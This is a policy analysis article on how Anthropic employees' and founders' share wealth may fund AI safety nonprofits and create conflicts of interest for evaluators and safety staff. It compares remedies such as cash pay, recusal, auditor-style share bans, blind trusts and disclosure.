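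The adviser expected almost no donations on that scale before the company was listed. In the employee share sale early that year, staff had sold about $5 billion of shares, with a limit of $10 million each. Their donor-advised funds had sold only $250 million, because either Anthropic or the funds' operators had imposed restrictions. The adviser thought large donations would begin three to nine months after a listing.

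A later LessWrong post broke down a similar estimate. Its guesses were that founders would spend 17% of their wealth on useful AI safety work and employees would donate 14% of theirs well, and that founders owned 10% of the company and employees 24%. Better figures from the listing showed that the founders' share was about right but the employees' was too high, since their $235 billion in options and awards was about 16% of the $1.5 trillion valuation. The table applies the post's spending and donation percentages to the holdings at the offer price.

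| | Holdings at the offer price | Share guessed to go to useful AI safety work | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | $139 billion | 17% | $24 billion |
| Employees | $235 billion | 14% | $33 billion |
| Total | $374 billion | 15% | $57 billion |

The post put all philanthropic spending on AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion, so $57 billion would pay for more than 35 years at that rate. The ownership figures are now fairly solid, but the percentages are still guesses. The post also assumed that employees had pledged 65% of their stake, but the donations reported under Anthropic's matching scheme came to less than a tenth of it. If employees gave only 5% to useful safety work, their contribution would fall from $33 billion to $12 billion, still several times the field's annual spending.

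Reporting since the listing has covered charity in general more than AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculates that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. If that means 5% of the shares in existence after the offering, the fund would have been worth about $56 billion at $83 a share. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly supports global health charities, to $1 billion.

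Much of this money may arrive slowly or go elsewhere. The lock-up delays many employees' gifts until spring. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money is hard. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired many effective altruists, hopes the new donors will concentrate on extreme poverty. By March, Anthropic employees had already given $401,250 to four candidates' campaigns, including those of prominent supporters of AI regulation.

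A nonprofit that expands before the money arrives could lose funding it was counting on, as the FTX Future Fund's grantees did. Jeff Kaufman, the donor who considered giving early because of Anthropic, told Transformer that the danger of having to return donations was smaller this time. Even if AI shares collapsed, nobody would have a claim on donations employees had already made from honestly earned shares. Shares not yet donated could still lose most of their value.

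### When the donors own part of the company under review

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in February 2026, recommends that AI companies pay independent bodies to review what they say about safety. It requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might become reviewers.

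A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares can therefore still depend on people who do. If it gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic employees, it could lose donations by publishing a harsh report on the company. Some donors may think the report unfair and stop giving. If the report also lowers the share price, the others will have less to give. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

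An essay on the EA Forum in March argued that donors could weaken oversight without pressuring anyone, just by funding the work they sincerely believe in. Suppose that strict and lenient evaluators start with equal budgets, and that the lenient ones' budgets grow by 40% a year and the strict ones' by 10%. After five years, the strict evaluators would have 23% of the money instead of half, even though no evaluator had changed a finding. The essay compared this with a drug company that funds the institute testing its products. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute would struggle to survive if it had to report that a drug did not work.

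A commenter on LessWrong made a similar argument based on people's beliefs rather than their self-interest. The commenter expected Anthropic's owners to fund inoffensive research that labs were already doing, because people who work there tend to believe that AI can be made safe without a pause. Another commenter objected that Anthropic's leaders had said it would be good to have the option to slow down. The first conceded that they probably did not favour faster progress for its own sake, but still expected them to give little to groups that campaign for a pause. An outsider would find it very hard to tell honest disagreement from a wish to protect the shares, and either would have the same effect on who gets funded.

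### What nonprofits will accept

METR has one of the strictest donation rules. In March it told Transformer that it did not take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. In practice it was usually stricter, and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. By November METR was telling donors that it could not accept gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This wording also covers gifts that an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund, because the employee still directs the money despite no longer legally owning it.

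The wording does not clearly cover money given through a fund whose staff choose the recipients. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the Astralis Foundation among its supporters, and Transformer expects both to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. An employee who gives to such a fund has not directed the money to METR. Giving through a fund protects METR from any one donor's displeasure, but part of METR's budget could still come to depend on Anthropic's share price.

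The rule covers employees but not investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded with his wife. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. The labs also give METR free use of their models. METR discloses this and describes the amount as significant. It needs access to test the models, but a lab could make its work more expensive by withdrawing free access, so refusing donations does not make METR fully independent of the companies it studies.

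Other organisations treat lab money differently. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. In March the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees, according to Transformer. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their staff.

An organisation without a published rule does not necessarily take the money or soften its criticism of the labs. The Center for AI Safety, for example, signed the joint statement against Anthropic. MIRI has long opposed the race to build superintelligence, and according to Transformer, Anthropic's staff are unlikely to give MIRI much. A rule matters most for organisations like FAR AI, which has found flaws in Anthropic's models and helped OpenAI protect its own, because readers of such findings have reason to ask who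 paid for the work.

METR refuses money from lab employees but has so far still been able to pay high salaries. Its other large supporters include several big foundations and the Audacious Project, a fundraising programme run by TED. A less famous evaluator might not find enough donors unconnected to AI, and would then have to choose between accepting lab employees' money and staying small.

### The accusation against Coefficient Giving

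Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The charge is serious because Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. According to the LessWrong figures, its spending on AI safety in 2026 is $1.2 billion, three-quarters of all philanthropic money for nonprofits in the field.

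Coefficient Giving has several connections to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder as Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and his wife is the company's president. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the funder's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the nonprofit that now holds his stake still gains when the shares rise.

A grant-maker's connections do not show why it rejected an application. Coefficient Giving's staff may think that protests are ineffective or would make it harder to persuade governments. The accusation would be much stronger if the staff had judged PauseAI's work good and still refused to fund it, or if they regularly turned away groups that criticised Anthropic in particular.

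Transformer published a statement from Coefficient Giving about its work with other donors, but no direct reply to Elmore. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. In an October 2025 post calling for more funders of AI safety, Coefficient Giving had acknowledged the broader problem of its concentrated share of the field's money and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". The post does not address the charge about Anthropic, though an organisation that wanted to control the field would be unlikely to invite competitors.

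### Whether many donors are safer than one

Anthropic's employees could supply the competition that Coefficient Giving asked for. A nonprofit that gets $7.5 million of its $10 million budget from one grant-maker could lose three-quarters of its money if it offends that grant-maker. If 75 employees gave $100,000 each instead, offending one of them would cost the nonprofit 1% of its budget. After a rejection, Elmore's organisation could also approach thousands of potential donors, and would need to convince only a few.

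These donors disagree with one another. Several endorsed Coxon's criticism of their own employer, and more than 500 signed the July petition on slowing AI development. Some might well fund outside criticism that Coefficient Giving would not fund. Wenar warned about accountability but also said he would be very enthusiastic if employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they know more about it than anyone else.

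The 75 donors would still share an interest in the same company. If a finding halved Anthropic's share price and their gifts fell in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $3.75 million, even if every donor admired the nonprofit's honesty. The donors may also support the same groups, because busy people with no experience of philanthropy often rely on advisers. Transformer points out that Coefficient Giving's call for new funders will achieve little if Anthropic's employees let Coefficient Giving decide for them. The defence is therefore convincing for donors who choose independently, but much weaker for those who give to the same few funds.

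Donors could reduce the shared interest by selling their shares as soon as the lock-up allows and giving cash. One LessWrong post recommends selling for a different reason. It argues that so much AI safety funding already depends on Anthropic that, if the company thrives, other donors will be rich too and an extra dollar will do less good. The post very roughly estimates that selling a tenth of all the company's shares over six months would lower the price by 8%. A donor who has sold everything loses no money when an evaluator criticises Anthropic, although one who still works there may dislike the criticism.

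To make its warning testable within five years, the EA Forum essay predicted that wealth from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, that groups calling for binding limits on AI would grow more slowly than the rest, and that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The 40% prediction could easily come true. If other donors kept giving $1.6 billion a year, a little under $1.1 billion a year from Anthropic's founders and staff would be enough, which is less than 2% of the $57 billion estimate. That would show that the field depended on Anthropic wealth, but not that the donors were weakening oversight. Evidence of weaker oversight would have to come from which groups grew and what they were willing to publish.

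Government money could keep that share lower. The UK institute helps fund METR, and so helps support salaries much higher than those it pays its own researchers. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces part of the European Union's AI law. Governments have their own interests, such as attracting AI companies to their countries, and a new minister can cut a budget. But a government grant does not shrink when an evaluator's report lowers a lab's share price.

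## Rules for separating pay from safety decisions

An outside evaluator can refuse a lab's money, but a lab has to pay its own safety staff. When Carlsmith explained why he was accepting his shares, he listed four policies that could replace a personal decision like his. A lab could give shares to nobody, give its safety staff cash of equal value instead, or pay them less. If it did none of these, people in the field could pressure safety staff to turn down their shares. He was not sure which policy would be best.

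### What Carlsmith's options would cost

The table is based on the assumption that each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees receives $650,000 a year in shares and bonuses on top of a $350,000 salary, like the mid-level lab researcher described earlier. Another assumption is that 300 of them work on safety.

| Policy | Yearly cost to the lab | Who might leave or stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of shares for everyone | $3.4 billion | People in any team who expect the shares to soar |
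| Cash instead of shares for safety staff | $195 million | Safety researchers who expect the same |
| No shares and no extra cash for safety staff | Saves $195 million | Strong researchers who care about both safety and money |
| Social pressure to refuse shares | None directly | People who mind what their colleagues think |

Anthropic could afford even the first policy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, so the policy's $3.4 billion cost is about 5% of a year's revenue at that rate. Buying out the $232 billion of shares that staff already have would be much harder, because Anthropic had only $131 billion in hand before the listing and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

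A young lab with little revenue could not replace shares with cash, and a rich one that did so alone would lose people to rivals that still offered shares. If the labs agreed to stop offering shares, they would face the same antitrust law as charities that agree on salaries. But banning shares for everyone is the only one of the four policies that covers a lab's leaders, whose conflict of interest Carlsmith considered the worst.

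Paying only the safety staff in cash instead of shares would cost Anthropic about 0.3% of its revenue. A candidate who expects the shares to double would still see cash equal to their current value as a pay cut. Some of those who accepted the cash would doubt that the company will do so well, and that doubt may be useful in someone who judges its models. The lab would also have to pay the cash as the work is done. If it spread the money over four years and cancelled the unpaid part when someone resigned, a worried employee would have the same reason to delay resigning as one with unvested shares.

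The third policy is cheap but could weaken the safety team. Carlsmith suspects that many strong AI researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also care a lot about money, and that this group is growing as safety becomes more prominent. By the figures above, such a researcher could earn $1 million improving models or $350,000 testing them, perhaps at the same company.

Social pressure is also a problem because nobody can check whether it has worked. Employees do not publish their holdings, so someone could keep their shares and let friends believe they had refused them. Carlsmith pointed out that the pressure could apply to all of a lab's employees, which would at least keep it from making safety jobs pay less than the rest.

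### Forced sales and recusal in government

American law deals with the same conflict among federal officials. It is a crime for an official to take part personally and substantially in a matter that would affect the value of their own shares, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in the listed companies involved in a matter, while the typical Anthropic employee holds more than 600 times that amount.

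An official with a larger stake can either stay out of the matter (recusal) or sell the stake. Selling might bring a large tax bill, so Congress created the certificate of divestiture. According to the U.S. Code, this document identifies the property an official will sell and states that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the rules on conflicts of interest. The official must obtain it before selling. If they put the proceeds into government bonds or an approved diversified fund within 60 days, they owe no capital gains tax until they sell the replacement.

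For someone with $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing, the federal tax could be about $2.4 million, so the certificate leaves much more money invested. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which collects the rules of federal agencies, says the relief is meant to attract and keep highly qualified staff and to assure the public of the government's integrity.

Lab employees cannot get a certificate while they work at a lab. A researcher who leaves Anthropic to test models for the US government could get one, but it would not help with shares that a lock-up prevents them from selling. The certificate covers only capital gains. Employees owe ordinary income tax on restricted stock units when they receive the shares, so the relief would be worth most to early staff who bought their shares cheaply years ago. Congress could offer the same relief to safety staff who sell while still at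 a lab, but taxpayers would be helping some very rich people to diversify.

There is little evidence on whether these rules improve officials' decisions, and the rules leave gaps. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 2,600 federal officials had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. Such investments are usually legal as long as the official takes no part in decisions about the company.

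Recusal would hardly work inside a lab. A Treasury official who owns shares in one bank can leave that bank to a colleague and do the rest of the job. But almost all of a safety tester's work at Anthropic concerns Anthropic, so a tester who stayed out of every matter that could affect its shares would have almost nothing to do. Recusal is more practical at an outside evaluator such as METR, where a former Anthropic employee could work on other labs' models until they had sold their Anthropic shares. However, a harsh finding about OpenAI might still raise the value of those shares.

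### What auditors may own

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accountant is not independent if the accounting firm, certain staff or their immediate families have any direct investment in a company the firm audits, including stocks, bonds and options. This applies regardless of the size of the investment, the auditor's character or the particular decision being made.

When the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, revised the rules in 2000, it reasoned that independence is a state of mind, which other people can generally assess only from outward facts. An auditor therefore fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew those facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. By this standard, it would not matter that the Anthropic employee was sure his shares did not affect him.

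A ban still needs someone to enforce it. In January 2000, the SEC published a review that found 8,064 breaches of the independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Nearly half of the firm's partners admitted to at least one. Many of the breaches were probably careless, since partners had to keep track of thousands of clients. A lab's safety staff would only have to avoid their employer's shares, and the lab records who receives them. Shares in rival labs, and in funds that invest in those labs, would be harder to track.

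Deciding whom the ban should cover is harder. The SEC's rule for auditors covers the audit team and everyone in its chain of command. At a lab, that chain runs from the tester through the head of the safety team to the chief executive. If the ban stopped below the chief executive, the final decision would remain with someone who, at Anthropic, held about $19.9 billion of shares at the offer price. Including him would require the founders to give up nearly all their wealth in the company.

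An accounting firm avoids this difficulty because its partners are not the client's employees. The rule therefore suits outside reviewers better than a lab's own staff, although a reviewer can still depend on the client's fees. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors tended to favour an imaginary client even though they owned none of its shares.

### Selling when the shares are locked up

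A lab that required its safety staff to sell their shares would have to give them a way to do it, which before a listing means a tender offer or a buyback. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, says that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in summer 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In earlier sales, OpenAI had brought in outside investors to buy the shares. A private lab with enough cash can therefore buy its safety staff's shares itself, and 300 people would be a small part of a sale that size.

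Optional share sales are not enough to separate pay from safety decisions, because staff can choose to keep their shares. According to 金融界, Anthropic employees sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some staff preferred to wait for the listing. The share price has since risen severalfold. A compulsory sale would have cost a safety researcher that gain, and a lab that imposed one would probably have to pay more to recruit.

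The lock-up now causes a different delay. Suppose a tester had $10 million of vested Anthropic shares at the offer price, subject to the general schedule for staff. They could sell $1 million on the first day and another $3.5 million after the company publishes its results for 2026. Even if they sold at every opportunity, they would still hold $5.5 million in the spring. MarketWatch reports that the remaining shares can be sold in batches after each set of results, roughly every two weeks.

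A lock-up is a contract, so a company and its banks can exempt a small group from it. Investors might dislike seeing safety staff sell first, unless the company announced in advance that their jobs required it. OpenAI has time to arrange this, since in August it expected to list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

Once a lab's shares are publicly listed, safety staff face another obstacle to selling them. American law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public does not have, and a tester who has just found a serious flaw in an unreleased model may have such information. The usual solution is a trading plan, in which an employee sets the dates or prices of future sales while they have no such information. An ordinary employee must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale. A lab could make such a plan a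 condition of joining the safety team. Testers' financial conflict of interest would then shrink on a schedule they could not change in response to the latest results.

### Blind trusts and gifts

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them about purchases or sales. The owner gradually stops knowing what they own, so they cannot favour it. Federal officials can use certified blind and diversified trusts under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General Provisions*.

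A blind trust works badly for someone whose wealth is in a single company. An employee who puts $10 million of Anthropic shares into a trust knows what is in it, and knows during the lock-up that the trustee cannot have sold much. The federal rules allow for this by treating the original shares as the official's own interest until the trustee reports selling all or nearly all of them. Ordering the trustee to sell as soon as possible would help, but the secrecy would add little because the order to sell is what would remove the conflict.

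An irrevocable gift removes the donor's personal gain at once, but a matched gift can increase the total that the donor cares about losing, as the example of the early employee showed. The remedy, as with the trust, is for the charity or donor-advised fund to sell both the donated shares and the company's matching shares. After that, the share price no longer affects how much the donor's causes receive. Donors who expect the shares to keep rising will find this hard to accept, since they would be giving up money they believe could save lives.

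### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, notes that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. A lab's risk report could, for example, state how many shares each author owns, so that readers can decide how far to trust the report.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can correct for an adviser's financial incentive when they know about it. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they earned more for high guesses. When the volunteers also knew how the advisers were paid, the suggestions rose to about $24. The volunteers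 discounted this advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues say disclosure made the advice worse because advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and because they expected the volunteers to discount whatever they said. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms and found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it beside unbiased advice.

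Other experiments on disclosure have had more encouraging results, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. They think disclosure is still a poor protection in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and conclude that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

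A lab's safety team is closer to the medical case. A tester who blames 3 awkward results out of 200 on a flaw in the test is probably sincere, and outsiders may have no access to the unreleased model, in which case the public cannot get a second opinion from a competitor. A reader who learns that the tester has $10 million of shares still cannot tell whether the true risk is slightly higher than reported or ten times as high. Disclosure might do less harm at a lab than in the coin-jar experiment, because the advisers there had a direct reason to exaggerate to strangers, while a tester's colleagues can check the work. A second assessment by someone without shares, published beside the lab's own, would give readers the comparison that helped in the 2011 study.

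Moore's own advice, in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, is to try to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of just disclosing them.

### Rules that exist now

Anthropic has strict rules for the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are not on its staff. They own no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement that the economist Ben Bernanke had joined the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trustees to be independent enough to balance the interests of shareholders against those of the public.

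Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy. People without shares therefore have some control over who checks the work of people who hold shares, although Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

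Anthropic does not appear to have published any rule that limits what its safety staff may own. It had no general ban on shares when Carlsmith joined, since he was free to accept them. Other labs may have unpublished rules, but none is known to pay its safety staff only in cash.

Published rules at nonprofits are also hard to find. METR restricts whose donations it accepts, but those restrictions don't cover what its staff own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, mentions that the research nonprofit GovAI publishes its approach to conflicts of interest.

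Government staff face much clearer limits. As civil servants, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute must declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and must follow instructions to keep, sell or transfer them. Officials at the European AI Office may not keep a stake in a company under the office's authority if the stake could impair their independence. A British researcher earning £145,000 a year could therefore have to sell a few thousand pounds of shares before testing a model, while the lab employees who tested it first might hold shares worth millions.
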